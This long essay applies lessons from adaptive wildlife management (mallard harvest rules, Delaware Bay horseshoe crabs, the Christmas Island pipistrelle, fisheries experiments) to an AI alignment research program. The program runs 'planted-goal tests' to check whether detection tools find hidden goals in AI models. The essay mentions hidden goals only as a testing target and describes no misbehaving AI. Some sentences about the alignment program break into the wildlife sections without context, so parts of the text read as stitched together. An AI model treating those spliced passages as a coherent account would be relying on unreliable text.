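Mallards make up a large part of the American duck harvest, so the agency built the program around them, especially those that breed in the middle of the continent. Biologists had long argued about how hunting affects their numbers. The agency represented the competing views with four models, each combining one of two accounts of how ducks die with one of two accounts of how they breed.

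If hunting mortality is additive, hunting deaths add to natural deaths, so more hunting means fewer ducks in spring. If it is compensatory, natural deaths fall as hunting deaths rise, up to a point, because many of the ducks shot would have died anyway. If reproduction depends strongly on density, mallards raise many more young when there are fewer of them, so the population recovers quickly; if the dependence is weak, it recovers slowly. Additive mortality with weak density dependence calls for the most cautious hunting limits, and compensatory mortality with strong density dependence allows the most generous ones.

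All four models started with equal weight. The report for the 2022 season from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service gives the last weights before the pandemic interrupted the surveys:

| Hypothesis | Weight in 1995 | Weight in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Hunting mortality is additive | 50% | 72% |
| Hunting mortality is compensatory | 50% | 28% |
| Reproduction depends weakly on density | 50% | over 99% |
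| Reproduction depends strongly on density | 50% | under 1% |

Each year, the agency uses each model to predict how many mallards will breed the following spring. Air crews then count ducks and ponds across the breeding grounds, and the agency updates the models' weights by Bayes' rule. Biologists also put leg bands on ducks before the hunting season and use the bands that hunters report to work out what share of the ducks were shot.

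### From duck numbers to hunting seasons

The agency can close the hunting season or make it restrictive, moderate or liberal. A computer solves a version of the recursive equation given earlier to find which choice would give the largest total long-run harvest for each combination of mallard and pond numbers. The number of ponds matters because mallards breed better in wet years.

The table shows part of the result for the central United States, from the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2024). It applies when the previous season was liberal. The season lengths and daily limits are for the Mississippi Flyway, one of four regions that follow the birds' migration routes.

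| Season | Days | Ducks per day | Expected share of adult male mallards shot | Mallards needed with 3 million ponds | With 5 million ponds | With 7 million ponds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restrictive | 30 | 3 | 5.5% | 4.75 million | 4.25 million | 3.5 million |
| Moderate | 45 | 6 | 9.4% | 5.75 million | 5.0 million | 4.25 million |
| Liberal | 60 | 6 | 11.1% | 6.0 million | 5.25 million | 4.5 million |

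The rule prescribes no hunting when there are fewer mallards than the restrictive season requires. In 2024 the crews counted 6.61 million mallards and 5.16 million ponds. Anyone with those two counts could have looked up the season the rule prescribed for 2025, which was liberal.

### What the agency learned about mallards

The data settled the question about reproduction but not the older one about hunting. After 24 years, the odds favored additive mortality by only about 2.6 to 1. With the probabilities assumed earlier, a single planted-goal test would change the odds on H1 by a factor of 4.

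The likely reason is that hunting hardly varied. The rule has prescribed liberal seasons so consistently that in 2024 the agency still had no experience with the restrictive or moderate seasons among its current options. An active program might have tried a moderate season deliberately. That would have reduced the mallard harvest by about 15%, but the difference might still have been too small to teach the agency much, since the number of ponds changes so much from year to year.

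This gap matters more now that mallard numbers have fallen again, as Split Reed's *Mallard Population Estimate Hits 33-Year Low* (2026) reports, although the total number of ducks is close to its long-term average. Some people blame modern hunting rules, while biologists quoted in Ducks Unlimited's *Waterfowl Season Outlook* blame drought and lost wetlands. Current hunting is still sustainable under the program's models, so another liberal season is likely in 2027–28. The biologists may well be right, but 25 years of nearly identical seasons are poor evidence for convincing a skeptic.

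The models could also all be wrong in the same direction. All four underestimated the change in the population between 1998 and 1999, which suggested that they left out something important. According to the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Adaptive Harvest Management* (2002), the agency then found that the models generally overestimated the population's growth rate, by 11%, and corrected them. Weights alone would not have revealed either problem, because they only rank the models against one another.

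By the 2024 season, the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service had replaced the four models with one, according to its *Adaptive Harvest Management Hunting Season Report 2024*. The new model estimates how much hunting adds to mortality and how much crowding reduces breeding, and either effect can fall anywhere between the extremes the old models assumed. Recent reports therefore no longer give model weights for these mallards. The alignment program might likewise have to replace H1 and H2 with a single model if its tools find some kinds of hidden goals and miss others.

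Adaptive management gave clearer answers to smaller questions. In 2002 the agency let hunting seasons open about a week earlier and close about a week later, and expected the rate at which hunters shot mallards to rise by about 15%. It rose by closer to 4%, though the agency warns that this was not a controlled experiment. Years of work on a new model also changed the hunting rule for pintails, another duck. The old rule allowed each hunter one pintail a day when the survey found 2.22 million, and the new rule allows three a day at 1.97 million.

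### The wrong objective

The calculation maximizes the number of ducks shot over the long run. Johnson and Pine report that managers came to see this as a poor surrogate for what people valued, which was hunters' participation and enjoyment. These goals can conflict. In the table above, with 5 million ponds, a fall from 5.25 million mallards to 4 million changes the season from the longest to none. Closing the season may produce more ducks to shoot later, but hunters who miss a year may not return.

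The flyway councils, through which state agencies advise on the rules, had already objected to closed seasons. In 2003 the agency agreed not to close the season while there were at least 5.5 million mallards. Five years later it stopped counting Alaskan birds as part of this population, so it had to lower the threshold. Subtracting the Alaskan birds gave 5.25 million, but closed seasons were 70% more frequent in simulations using that threshold, so the agency chose 4.75 million.

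In 2018 the Atlantic Flyway began basing its general duck season on four other kinds of duck rather than on mallards. It aims for 98% of the largest possible harvest, and giving up the last 2% usually leaves a larger population. At the agency's 2022 working group meeting, the flyway's representatives said the weight on each species reflects its importance to hunters in three parts of the region and how many days people spend hunting there. They expect those days to increase if the strategy is working.

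For mallards in the middle and west of the country, though, the stated objective in 2024 was still the largest long-term harvest. The U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's 2010 strategy had also aimed for a population of 8.5 million mallards, but that goal has since been dropped. So the double-loop learning that Johnson and Pine describe only partly happened, because managers recognized that the objective was wrong but worked around it instead of replacing it where the program began.

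In December 2020 the working group made it a priority to reconsider how the country manages duck hunting. A small team surveyed state and federal biologists and drafted a statement of the problem. According to the Mississippi Flyway's account in the U.S. Fish and Wildlife Service's *Harvest Management Working Group 2022 Annual Meeting Report*, the Pacific Flyway then wrote that the effort was unwarranted and beyond the group's powers. After a contentious call in April 2022, the Pacific Flyway promised comments within a month but never sent them, and the work stalled. The group returned to the subject at its 2023 meeting.

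### Horseshoe crabs and red knots

Delaware Bay, on the Atlantic coast, has a harder problem because horseshoe crab fishing there conflicts with an endangered-species program. Red knots are shorebirds that fly from southern South America to the Arctic each spring and stop at the bay to fatten on the crabs' eggs. Fishers catch the crabs for bait. Catches rose steeply in the 1990s, and the number of knots then fell.

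In 2012 the Atlantic States Marine Fisheries Commission, which coastal states use to manage shared fisheries, adopted an adaptive plan for Delaware Bay with rival models of how horseshoe crab numbers affect red knots. The plan's objective gave no value to catching female crabs unless there were at least 81,900 knots or the number of female crabs was close to the most the bay could support. Williams and Brown cite the plan as one of their examples of success. For the next ten years, it allowed fishers to take 500,000 males and no females each year.

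The commission adopted new models in 2022. The recommended catch limit based on those models was 125,000 females for the next year, and tens of thousands of people wrote in to object. The commission kept the new models but set the limit for females at zero, and it did so again in each of the next two years.

The ecologist Kevin Shoemaker, who reviewed the models for conservation groups, argued that the models linked the birds to the crabs so weakly that they would predict little harm to knots even if the crabs nearly vanished. The commission's scientists replied that the link had been weak over the range of crab numbers they had observed. Both can be true, but the catch had barely changed in ten years, so nobody had seen what happens outside that range.

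People also disagreed about how to measure the number of knots. In 2021 observers counted fewer than 7,000 at the peak of the migration, the lowest number on record. The models instead used repeated sightings of marked birds to estimate how many passed through over the whole season. That estimate was around 40,000 and roughly stable. The commission followed its rule while the rule prohibited catching females, and overrode it the first time the rule allowed it. That choice was defensible, because the data could show little about a larger catch and a population of long-lived crabs recovers slowly. But it means the formal objective left out some of the caution that the commission and the public wanted.

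### The Christmas Island pipistrelle

In other cases biologists recorded a decline carefully and no one acted on it in time. The Christmas Island pipistrelle was a bat that lived only on Christmas Island, an Australian territory in the Indian Ocean. Biologists found it common in 1984. They began monitoring it regularly in 1994 with detectors that pick up its calls, and by the mid-2000s their index based on those calls had dropped by roughly 90%.

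In January 2009, they found four bats at the last known communal roost and thought there might be 20 left in all. They asked for permission to breed the species in captivity. The government sought further expert advice and agreed on July 1. A team reached the island in August, found one bat and failed to catch it. Detectors last recorded its call on August 26.

Nobody ever established the cause, although possible causes included introduced snakes and ants. Researching the cause was reasonable, but there was a case for catching some bats whatever it was, since a captive group would have been useful insurance. Captive breeding might have failed, as no one had tried it with this species. Two of the island's lizards, the blue-tailed skink and Lister's gecko, were also close to disappearing in 2009. Park staff took some of each into captivity, and both species survive there.

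David Lindenmayer, Maxine Piggott and Brendan Wintle argue in *Counting the Books While the Library Burns* (2013) that a monitoring program for a threatened species should start with a plan of action and the level of decline at which managers will carry it out. If the pipistrelle declined at a steady rate, a plan set to begin when half the population was lost would have required managers to act before 2000, leaving them about ten years to learn how to keep the bats alive.

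A trigger would also have needed someone with the power to act on it. In *Acting Fast Helps Avoid Extinction* (2012), Tara Martin and colleagues compare the pipistrelle with the orange-bellied parrot, another Australian species that monitoring showed to be close to extinction. The parrot had an established recovery team, which moved quickly to bring more wild birds into captivity. Martin and colleagues attribute much of the difference to leadership and clear responsibility for decisions. A comparison of two species cannot prove this, especially since people already knew how to breed the parrot.

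### Do conservation managers use triggers?

Prue Addison, Carly Cook and Kelly de Bie looked for triggers in eight monitoring programs with the help of the people who ran the programs. They reported in a 2016 paper that only 10% of direct measures of biodiversity, such as the population of a native species, had a trigger, compared with 54% of indirect measures, which often tracked a threat. When a direct measure declined, managers were more likely to hold a review or consult someone.

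The managers wanted more triggers, but they lacked money and skilled staff, did not know enough about the ecology, and doubted that intervening would work. This helps explain the pattern, since it is much less obvious what to do about too few bats than about too many weeds. An alignment program could easily end up with a clear procedure for a broken testing server but none for a steady fall in the share of planted goals that line A's tools find. Eight programs are a small sample, though, and they were not chosen to represent conservation as a whole.

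Triggers can work when the response is a decision rather than a fixed action. Kruger National Park in South Africa sets "thresholds of potential concern" for conditions such as fire and vegetation, and when one is crossed, managers must investigate the cause and decide what to do. For most of the 1990s the park tried to let lightning start its fires, but people kept starting most of the fires. This crossed a threshold, and in 2002 the park adopted a different policy.

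### Why ducks were easier

Hunting seasons expire, so the agency has to set new ones every year, whether or not anything has gone wrong. The pipistrelle's managers had no such deadline, so they could put off captive breeding without announcing a decision. Setting seasons annually also limits the damage from a mistake, because the agency can shorten the next season.

One agency makes that choice, with advice from the flyway councils. States can set stricter limits, but nobody has to negotiate the federal limits from scratch each autumn. This arrangement helped much less when managers wanted to change the objective, because they treated that as a decision for all four flyways, and one flyway was enough to stop it.

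The program could also use an existing survey. Crews had counted ducks in much the same way since 1955, so it began with 40 years of data and did not have to secure funding for new monitoring. When the pandemic stopped the counts, the agency had to estimate the 2021 mallard population from its models, with a standard error of 1.43 million, nearly six times the figure for 2024. It still set seasons in both years without a survey. At a 2022 meeting, the Atlantic Flyway's representatives noted that nobody had sued. They also worried about future cuts, and the working group discussed how it might halve the monitoring budget.

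Hunters had little reason to resist a rule that consistently produced long seasons. The rules have been less generous for some other ducks, including scaup, a diving duck that has had restrictive limits for years. The agency kept those limits in 2025 even though the scaup count had risen to 4.07 million. This is better evidence that people will accept an unwelcome result, although a smaller limit on one species affects hunters much less than a closed season would.

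The legal basis for the yearly decision has changed. In August 2026, the U.S. Department of the Interior announced that the agency will set the federal conditions by memorandum instead of writing new regulations every year (*Interior Finalizes Streamlined Process for Migratory Game Bird Hunting Seasons*, 2026). The department says the agency will still review the biological data and decide on harvests annually.

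## Why do adaptive plans so often become fixed ones?

Most adaptive plans never reach the experimental stage. By 1997, Walters had taken part in 25 planning exercises. These led to seven large experiments, only two of which had adequate controls and replication. In two other exercises, the planners could not find a practical experiment to run. Seven more turned into long programs of data collection and computer modeling, and most of the rest left no visible product.

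Walters's later review, *Is adaptive management helping to solve fisheries problems?*, covers more than 100 cases and is no more encouraging. Only a handful of the programs carried out an experimental plan, and even those had serious problems with monitoring. The review attributes most of the failures to a lack of money for monitoring, decision makers who would not admit uncertainty, and having no one willing to do the hard work of leading a new program.

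### How the counts depend on definitions

Other reviewers started from published articles rather than their own experience. Westgate, Likens and Lindenmayer (2013), in *Adaptive management of biological systems*, searched the literature on ecology, fisheries, forestry and conservation up to October 2011. McFadden, Hiller and Tyre (2011), in *Evaluating the Efficacy of Adaptive Management Approaches*, searched eight leading journals from 2000 to 2009.

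| Reviewers | Starting point | Test | Number that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walters | 25 planning exercises | Led to a large experiment | 7 (28%) |
| Westgate and colleagues | 1,336 articles | Claimed to carry out adaptive management | 61 (5%) |
| McFadden and colleagues | 96 articles | Managers acted, monitored the outcome and used it in the next decision, or improved an existing program | 13 (14%) |

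Most of the 1,336 articles only discuss or recommend adaptive management, so the 5% is not a success rate. A better starting point is the 54 separate projects described in the 61 articles. The articles give quantitative results for 27 of these projects, and for 13 they compare the results with an explicit model of the system. (The review's abstract describes the 13 more loosely, as projects with published monitoring data.) So about a quarter of the projects passed a fairly demanding test. Only three of the 13 had run for more than ten years, according to the durations listed by Westgate and colleagues.

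Searches like these miss some successes. The final 13 include neither of the large Australian experiments and no fisheries projects, although adaptive management began in fisheries. Westgate and colleagues suspect that many good examples appear only in agency reports, and McFadden and colleagues point out that managers who succeed may have no interest in publishing. The searches also miss failures, since researchers rarely write up a project that stopped halfway. Westgate and colleagues found 58 articles about projects that were just starting, almost as many as described projects in progress or complete. Many of the 58 were recent, so researchers may not have had time to report on some of those projects.

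The definition of adaptive management matters at least as much. Walters uses the term as a synonym for "experimental management", so his definition would exclude the American duck program, which has never deliberately varied its hunting seasons to learn. The definition Westgate and colleagues used includes that program and also Glen Canyon, where officials have often declined to act on what scientists learned. No review seems to have counted how often a disappointing result changed a decision, which would be the most useful figure for an alignment program.

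### Nine ways to fail

Allen and Gunderson (2011), in *Pathology and failure in the design and implementation of adaptive management*, sort the common failures into nine "pathologies":

1. People with a stake in the decision take no real part in it.
2. Experiments prove too difficult.
3. Managers suppress surprises.
4. Staff follow a standard recipe instead of thinking about the case.
5. Study and discussion continue while action is always put off.
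6. Managers learn something but do not change policy.
7. Decision makers avoid hard truths because they dislike risk.
8. Nobody leads.
9. The effort goes into planning and not into acting.

Some of these overlap, and most describe what a failing program looks like more than why people let it fail. Allen and Gunderson also stress that adaptive management suits only some problems, so some failures come from using it where it could not have worked.

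### Modeling in place of experiments

A model should narrow the choices and show which experiment is worth running. On the Kootenai River, young white sturgeon stopped surviving after engineers built Libby Dam in Montana. Walters and Josh Korman modeled the possible explanations. The loss of backwaters should have caused the failure many years earlier than it happened, and the loss of nutrients several years later. Only the reduction in summer flows fit the timing. The model alone could therefore save managers from spending money on fertilizer or new backwaters to help the sturgeon.

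In many other cases, people kept improving the model because they believed a good enough one would make the experiment unnecessary. At one workshop, an agency representative called the participants' work "toy models" that "real models" should eventually replace. Walters explains that a larger model may be no more accurate, because every added detail needs another number, usually with less field data behind it. Errors also carry through the calculation. The number of fish that reach age one is the number of eggs multiplied by the shares of eggs, fry and juveniles that survive. If the estimate for one stage is half the true value, the result will be half what it should be, even if the other estimates are correct.

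Even a model that fits the past perfectly may be wrong about a new policy. Power plants on the Hudson River drew in and killed striped bass larvae, and biologists disagreed about how much this harmed the population. One group built models in which the surviving larvae did better when there were fewer of them, which largely made up for the losses. A reviewer pointed out that the group's evidence was a steady decline in survival through the 1980s, which other changes in the river, such as the drop in nutrients from better sewage treatment, could explain just as well. More modeling could not separate the two explanations, because both causes had changed over the same years.

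The alignment program has the same problem if H1 and H2 explain equally well how line A's tools perform on today's AI models.

### Monitoring budgets

Monitoring costs money every year, and its results may not be useful for a decade. Experiments make monitoring more expensive because scientists have to measure several treatments at several sites. Walters found that managers usually saved money by testing fewer treatments or running the experiment for less time, rather than by finding cheaper ways to collect the data.

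Shrinking a test can destroy its value. The planted-goal test, for example, became worthless when its accuracy fell from 80% to 60%. A program that halves its testing budget may get no benefit from the money it still spends.

Some methods are cheaper. In British Columbia, researchers studying sport fishing paid lodge owners to record catches and tagged fish on more than 12 experimental lakes. Westgate and colleagues recommend attaching experiments to work that will happen anyway, as one project did by arranging its treatments around planned logging.

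The evidence that monitoring costs end projects is weaker than the frequency of the complaint suggests. Westgate and colleagues found no published case in which the authors said the need for monitoring had ended a project. But people seldom publish unfinished studies, and those who do seldom explain why they stopped.

### Careers and credibility

Changing a plan threatens people whose jobs depend on it. Walters accuses both researchers and managers of "deplorable self-interest" and thinks many scientists see large experiments as competition. An experiment on a whole river can show what a policy does without explaining each step that leads to the result, so a study of one of those steps may become unnecessary. Scientists can nearly always offer to measure another step, and administrators cannot tell which offers are realistic until several projects have failed. Walters suggests giving these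 scientists a part in the experiment, since large contrasts between treatments also create good conditions for their research.

Managers worry instead that changing course will imply that an earlier decision was poor. Johnson and Pine argue that an agency that rewards compliance more reliably than candor will gradually fill its senior posts with people who avoid open uncertainty. Universities offer little encouragement either. Westgate and colleagues compared each of their 61 articles on adaptive management with one published just before it in the same journal, and found that the adaptive management articles had attracted no more citations. Citations are a crude measure of what helps a career, but universities do use them.

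Adaptive plans can become fixed even when everyone acts in good faith. A researcher who has spent five years on line A knows more ways a planted-goal test could go wrong than anyone else. When the tools miss the goal, that researcher will have the longest list of reasons to discount the result, and some of those reasons may be correct.

Admitting uncertainty can also weaken someone's position in a negotiation. According to Walters, scientists who estimate fish stocks routinely report more confidence than their data justify because they expect the fishing industry to seize on the highest number in any range they give. This pressure has eased where managers have adopted a rule of assuming the worst when unsure.

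Walters's best example of a missed opportunity comes from the Columbia River. In the 1990s, dam operators released extra water each spring to carry young salmon to the sea faster, which cost more than $40 million a year in lost electricity. Hatchery practices, habitat and ocean conditions were changing at the same time, so nobody could tell whether the extra water helped. The agencies would have learned more and lost less electricity by alternating extra and ordinary flows in two-year blocks. But proposing this would have meant admitting that they were spending $40 million a year on a guess. Walters believes officials would gain credibility from such an admission, but concedes that too few have tried it to provide much evidence either way.

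### Costs now, benefits later

For an official, waiting is often the sensible choice. Acting brings immediate complaints and the risk of a public failure. If the official waits, the problem may correct itself, as when a fish stock recovers because ocean conditions improve, or a successor may have to deal with it. Better analysis doesn't change these incentives, so Walters thinks refining the analysis is often a waste of time.

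Delay also has costs, but they are easy to overlook. On the Hudson, nuclear plants could have coordinated their refueling shutdowns so that they killed many larvae in one year and fewer in the next. Biologists could then have measured the effect on striped bass. The experiment would have cost several million dollars a year. Environmental groups wanted cooling towers, which could have cost as much as $1 billion. Walters argues that if there was even a 10% chance that a court or legislature would order the towers, the status quo had an expected cost of $100 million, much more than the experiment.

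The argument holds only if the experiment would have made such an order less likely. But the experiment might have shown that the plants did more harm than anyone thought, or the environmental groups might have demanded the towers whatever it showed. A company that fears either outcome has a reason to avoid the experiment. Walters lists how to persuade such companies among the questions he could not answer.

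### Conflicts over ends

No experiment can settle a dispute about what people want. In the Florida Everglades, an endangered bird called the snail kite does well in a pool that engineers created, so restoring the natural water flow would put the bird at risk. On the Kootenai, the sturgeon need spring floods, but floods would damage a rainbow trout fishery that has developed below the dam. Officials are tempted to compromise on a modest flood, which might harm the trout yet still be too small for the sturgeon to spawn. By 1997, Walters had found power companies and other water users fairly flexible and thought that conflicts between ecological goals had become the larger obstacle.

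Johnson and Pine treat disputes about facts and disputes about values differently. If people disagree about what an action will do, scientists can add each plausible view to the set of rival models. Disagreement about how much the results matter instead requires a way to weigh objectives against each other. A program that confuses the two kinds of dispute can spend years collecting data that will not change anyone's mind.

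Even a well-organized process may not keep the conflict inside it. On the Missouri River, some members of the official stakeholder committee also worked outside it to limit what the recovery program could do. An alignment program could face a similar conflict. If it reported a detection rate of 70%, a developer eager to release a model and a researcher who wanted a delay might both accept the figure and still disagree about what to do.

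### Results that change nothing

A disappointing result nearly always has more than one possible explanation. After the mid-1970s, fewer of the coho and chinook salmon released by hatcheries in British Columbia survived at sea. The hatcheries had been releasing more fish, which could have caused crowding, but ocean temperatures and currents had changed too. Supporters of the hatcheries blamed the ocean, while critics suspected that the extra hatchery fish were failing to help and were also reducing the survival of wild salmon.

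If both sides had agreed in advance to try cutting releases once survival fell below a set rate, the decline would have led to an experiment instead of an argument. By the time scientists proposed the experiment, it meant giving up catches worth $10 million to $100 million a year, depending on how one values recreational fishing. Without a rule agreed in advance, the people running the current program can wait for better data, and the program continues by default.

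Johnson and Pine recommend that every program record its objectives, models, actions and results, with the reasons for any change, and update the record in each cycle. When staff leave, their replacements can then see what the program was trying to learn. The record also makes it harder to revise a prediction after seeing the result. But no one has to act on the record, or on a trigger that officials may overrule, as at Glen Canyon.

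### Law and courts

In the United States, a federal agency usually has to analyze the environmental effects of a major decision before making it, and opponents can challenge the decision in court. A settled plan gives judges something definite to review. If the agency later changes the plan, it may have to redo some of the analysis, and opponents may get another chance to sue. So once a plan has survived a lawsuit, the agency has a good reason to leave it alone.

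Courts have also rejected plans for being too vague. In 2007 a federal court in California ruled against the government's plan to protect the delta smelt, a small threatened fish, from pumps that send water south to farms and cities. Under the plan, experts would meet when conditions reached certain warning levels and recommend what to do, but nobody had to follow their advice. In 2011 an appeals court reviewed the government's decision to stop protecting grizzly bears around Yellowstone as a threatened species. The bears were losing an important food, the seeds of the whitebark pine, and the court held that a promise of adaptive management did not adequately address the uncertainty about how this loss would affect them.

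These judges objected to vague promises. An agency could respond with a fixed plan or with an adaptive one that states what it will do at each warning level. Walters observes that the pressure for adaptive management came largely from outside the agencies, through lawsuits and legislation.

Laws that protect a particular species can be harder to work around. In *Understanding and overcoming obstacles in adaptive management*, Månsson, Eriksson and colleagues describe how European law protected the barnacle goose when it was rare. It is now the most abundant goose in Europe and contributes to crop damage. Managers still cannot set a goal of reducing its numbers, although hunters may shoot goose species that are much less common. The law has no equivalent of a decision trigger for changing a species' protection once it recovers.

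### Technical shortcomings or incentives?

Johnson and Pine argue that adaptive management asks officials to be open about uncertainty and accountable for results over many years, while their institutions reward them for avoiding both. Failure is then predictable, even when everyone involved is competent and well-meaning. Failed programs are usually blamed on poor models, inadequate monitoring, or planners who involved too few people, but Johnson and Pine think these problems are mostly symptoms.

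The most recent count of obstacles does not settle the matter. Månsson and colleagues read 65 papers on wildlife management and recorded every obstacle the authors mentioned. Among obstacles with empirical support, 73% arose within the management process, 14% came from law and institutions, and 13% from the ecosystem. The 73% is not clear evidence for the technical explanation, because the "process" group contains 11 of the 16 kinds of obstacle they distinguished, including poor leadership and officials' fear of bad publicity, which Johnson and Pine would call problems of incentives. The figures also show only how often authors mention an obstacle, which may have little to do with how much harm it does.

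Technique does seem to make some difference. McFadden and colleagues compared two schools of adaptive management. One tries to reach a shared understanding of the whole ecosystem first, often with a complex model. The other starts from the decision and its objectives and uses simpler models. Only 5 of the 46 articles from the ecosystem school (11%) described cases where managers had put the method into practice, compared with 7 of the 23 from the decision school (30%). The numbers are small, and the decision school may have chosen easier problems, but the result fits Walters's complaint about endless modeling.

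Incentives still better explain why so many plans stop before anyone acts. Many of the failed programs had expert modelers, including Walters, and on the Columbia the more informative design would also have been cheaper, so the agencies lacked neither skill nor money. Most of the experiments that went ahead had one lead agency and a few dedicated people, while planning stalled in the Everglades and on the Columbia and upper Mississippi, where several agencies shared authority.

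The incentive explanation has weaknesses too. Johnson and Pine base it on their experience and other people's writing, and present no new data. It can also explain too much, since one could blame any technical failure on someone's reluctance to pay for better work. But some obstacles really are technical. The halibut experiment would have been too risky under any system of incentives, and a cyclone spoiled the first round of the Great Barrier Reef experiment.

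The two explanations lead to different remedies. If the main problem is skill, an organization can train its staff or hire specialists. If the main problem is incentives, training will do little while changing course still hurts managers' careers. Johnson and Pine want to improve both skills and incentives, and they expect neither improvement to last without the other. They also propose a full-time "decision analyst" with no stake in the outcome, to keep the work tied to the agreed objectives. Researchers often take on this role informally, and they may steer the process toward their own views. In a program of 20 people who all work on line A or line B, it would be hard to find anyone without a stake.

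### The case for keeping to a plan

A program can be right to keep its plan when the evidence changes. Switching takes time away from research, and a program that ignores this loss will switch too often. Suppose all 20 researchers are on line A and the probability of H1 falls to 0.4. Line B is now expected to yield 56 units a year and line A 52. If retraining loses half a year's work, or 28 units, the program needs seven years on line B to recover the loss. Staying on line A is reasonable, even though the evidence now slightly favors line B. If the probability falls to 0.27, the gap between the lines grows to about 15 units a year, and the program would recover the loss in under two years. An outsider who sees only that the evidence has turned against line A could not tell whether the program was right to stay.

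Other people also rely on the plan. A farmer will not invest in new irrigation equipment if the water rules may change every spring, and an AI developer has little reason to build line A's tools into its release process if the program may stop maintaining them next year. Researchers who expect a transfer may not try to master a difficult method. They may also spend their time defending their line instead of working on it, particularly if the program reconsiders assignments after every new result.

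Flexibility can even defeat its own purpose. In 1977 the economists Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott gave the example of a government that wants to keep people from building on a flood plain. It announces that it will not pay for flood defenses there, but people build anyway because they expect that once the houses exist, the government will find it best to protect them. A government that could not reverse this decision would end up with fewer houses at risk. For the same reason, deadlines have little effect in a research program that always gives a struggling line of research one more year.

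Experiments also depend on commitment. On the North West Shelf, managers who reacted to each year's catch would have been more likely to settle on the wrong model. Political changes can cut an experiment short. Johnson and Pine warn that an election, a lawsuit or a burst of media attention can lead officials to abandon a decision rule they had already agreed to.

These are good arguments for keeping a plan in place for a stated period, or for fixing the rule by which it changes, as the southern bluefin tuna commission did. They don't justify leaving out the review date, because farmers and developers can plan around a date they know about. A program can also keep a commitment without claiming certainty. The 20 researchers could commit to line A for two years while stating that they put the probability of H1 at only 0.6.

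## Does alignment research meet the conditions for adaptive management?

Johnson and Pine want an agency to answer seven questions in writing before it calls a program adaptive. The questions come from a 2009 guide by the U.S. Interior Department. Staff trained in decision science would review the answers, and a senior manager would sign them. If the answer to any question is no, the agency should consider another method.

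For alignment research, the answers depend on who decides how to divide the 20 researchers' work between lines A and B. The researchers could be a team inside a lab (a company that builds AI models), the staff of an independent institute, or university groups that depend on one funder.

| Question | Lab team | Independent institute | Funder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the decision maker have the authority? | Mostly | Yes | Over money, not people |
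| Does the decision recur? | With each new model | With each new model | With each round of grants |
| Can the parties reconcile their values? | Partly | Probably | Partly |
| Is there a finite list of options? | Yes | Yes | Only the proposals it receives |
| Are there plausible models of what will happen? | Yes, for detecting goals | Yes, for detecting goals | Weak ones for comparing distant fields |
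| Can monitoring show the results? | Yes | Only with access to AI models | Mostly through grantees' reports |
| Can the decision maker change course later? | Within months | Unless donors restrict the money | When grants end |

An institute's director can move people from one line of research to another without outside approval. A team leader at a lab can usually do the same, unless executives want the staff or computing power for something else. A funder can stop paying for a line of research, but it cannot give a specialist in model internals the expertise to run behavioral tests.

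The decision recurs in all three settings because labs keep releasing new models. A funder that makes three-year grants all at once gets only three or four chances to reconsider in a decade. It could stagger the grants so that a third expire each year, and make a smaller decision every year.

On values, Johnson and Pine ask whether the main parties can compromise enough to agree on clear, measurable objectives. Agreement is easiest for the institute because it can hire people who share its aims. At a lab, the researchers may want to delay a release when line A finds something suspicious, while the product team wants to release on time. A funder's grantees may care more about understanding neural networks than about catching hidden goals.

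People disagree more deeply about whether anyone should be building stronger models now. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs the AI lab Anthropic, rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) wants a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. The 20 researchers can agree on a target for finding planted goals without resolving that argument.

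The team and the institute can easily list their options, since there are only 21 ways to split 20 people between two lines of research. A funder chooses among the proposals it receives, so a promising line that nobody applies to work on will be missing from its list unless it asks for proposals.

H1 and H2 predict different results on the planted-goal test, which is enough to decide the staff split. But a funder comparing line A with research on AI law needs to know how much each would reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and nobody has a good model of that. The funder needs conditional forecasts, which predict what will happen if it takes a particular action. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, but puts conditional questions first among the remaining challenges. A funder can therefore more easily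 get a good, cheap forecast of when the next model will arrive than of what its own money will achieve.

Monitoring is hardest for the institute, because it needs a lab's permission to see a model's internals. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows that such permission can be partial. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, studied how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It could publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other developers. METR could still learn from what it saw, but its readers could not check the reasoning. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it plans to give evaluators from several organizations about as much access as its own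 risk assessors have.

Access doesn't guarantee a clear answer either. According to *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* (Tadepalli, 2026), METR credited AI with 80% of the acceleration in Anthropic's research. Tadepalli puts the share below half, assuming Anthropic also gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as AI made them more productive. Halibut biologists had the same trouble separating the effects of fishing from those of natural conditions.

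The last question, freedom to change course, is hardest for the funder. If the funder provides most of a group's budget, ending the grant may close the group. The funder could not then easily revive line A if later results favored it. An institute has a similar problem when donors restrict their gifts to line A.

The staff split therefore meets the conditions for adaptive management at a lab, and at an institute that has secure access to models and unrestricted money. A funder meets them only if it keeps some money uncommitted and pays someone other than its grantees to run the tests.

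### Fast tests on short-lived models

An alignment research program can run a planted-goal test in weeks, while a manager of Fraser River sockeye waits four years for one generation to return. But AI models may change much more from one generation to the next than salmon do.

Epoch AI, a research organization, combines scores from many tests of AI ability into a single index. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models set a new record on the index, an average of one every 53 days. The longest gap between records was 104 days. The top score rose by 14 points a year, compared with 6 for the earlier kind of model, which did not reason at length before answering.

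The pace may still be increasing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026, beating the previous record of 169. Epoch AI's trend had implied a score of about 168 by then, with a 90% range of roughly 164 to 174. Bogaart and colleagues warn that this is only one data point. Even so, the best score has risen 48 points since GPT-4 appeared in March 2023, in less than one sockeye generation.

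A higher score does not show how much a model has changed in the ways that matter to line A. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested the index's two top-scoring models on Epoch AI's own tasks, and neither met the organization's standard for employees. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) find that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

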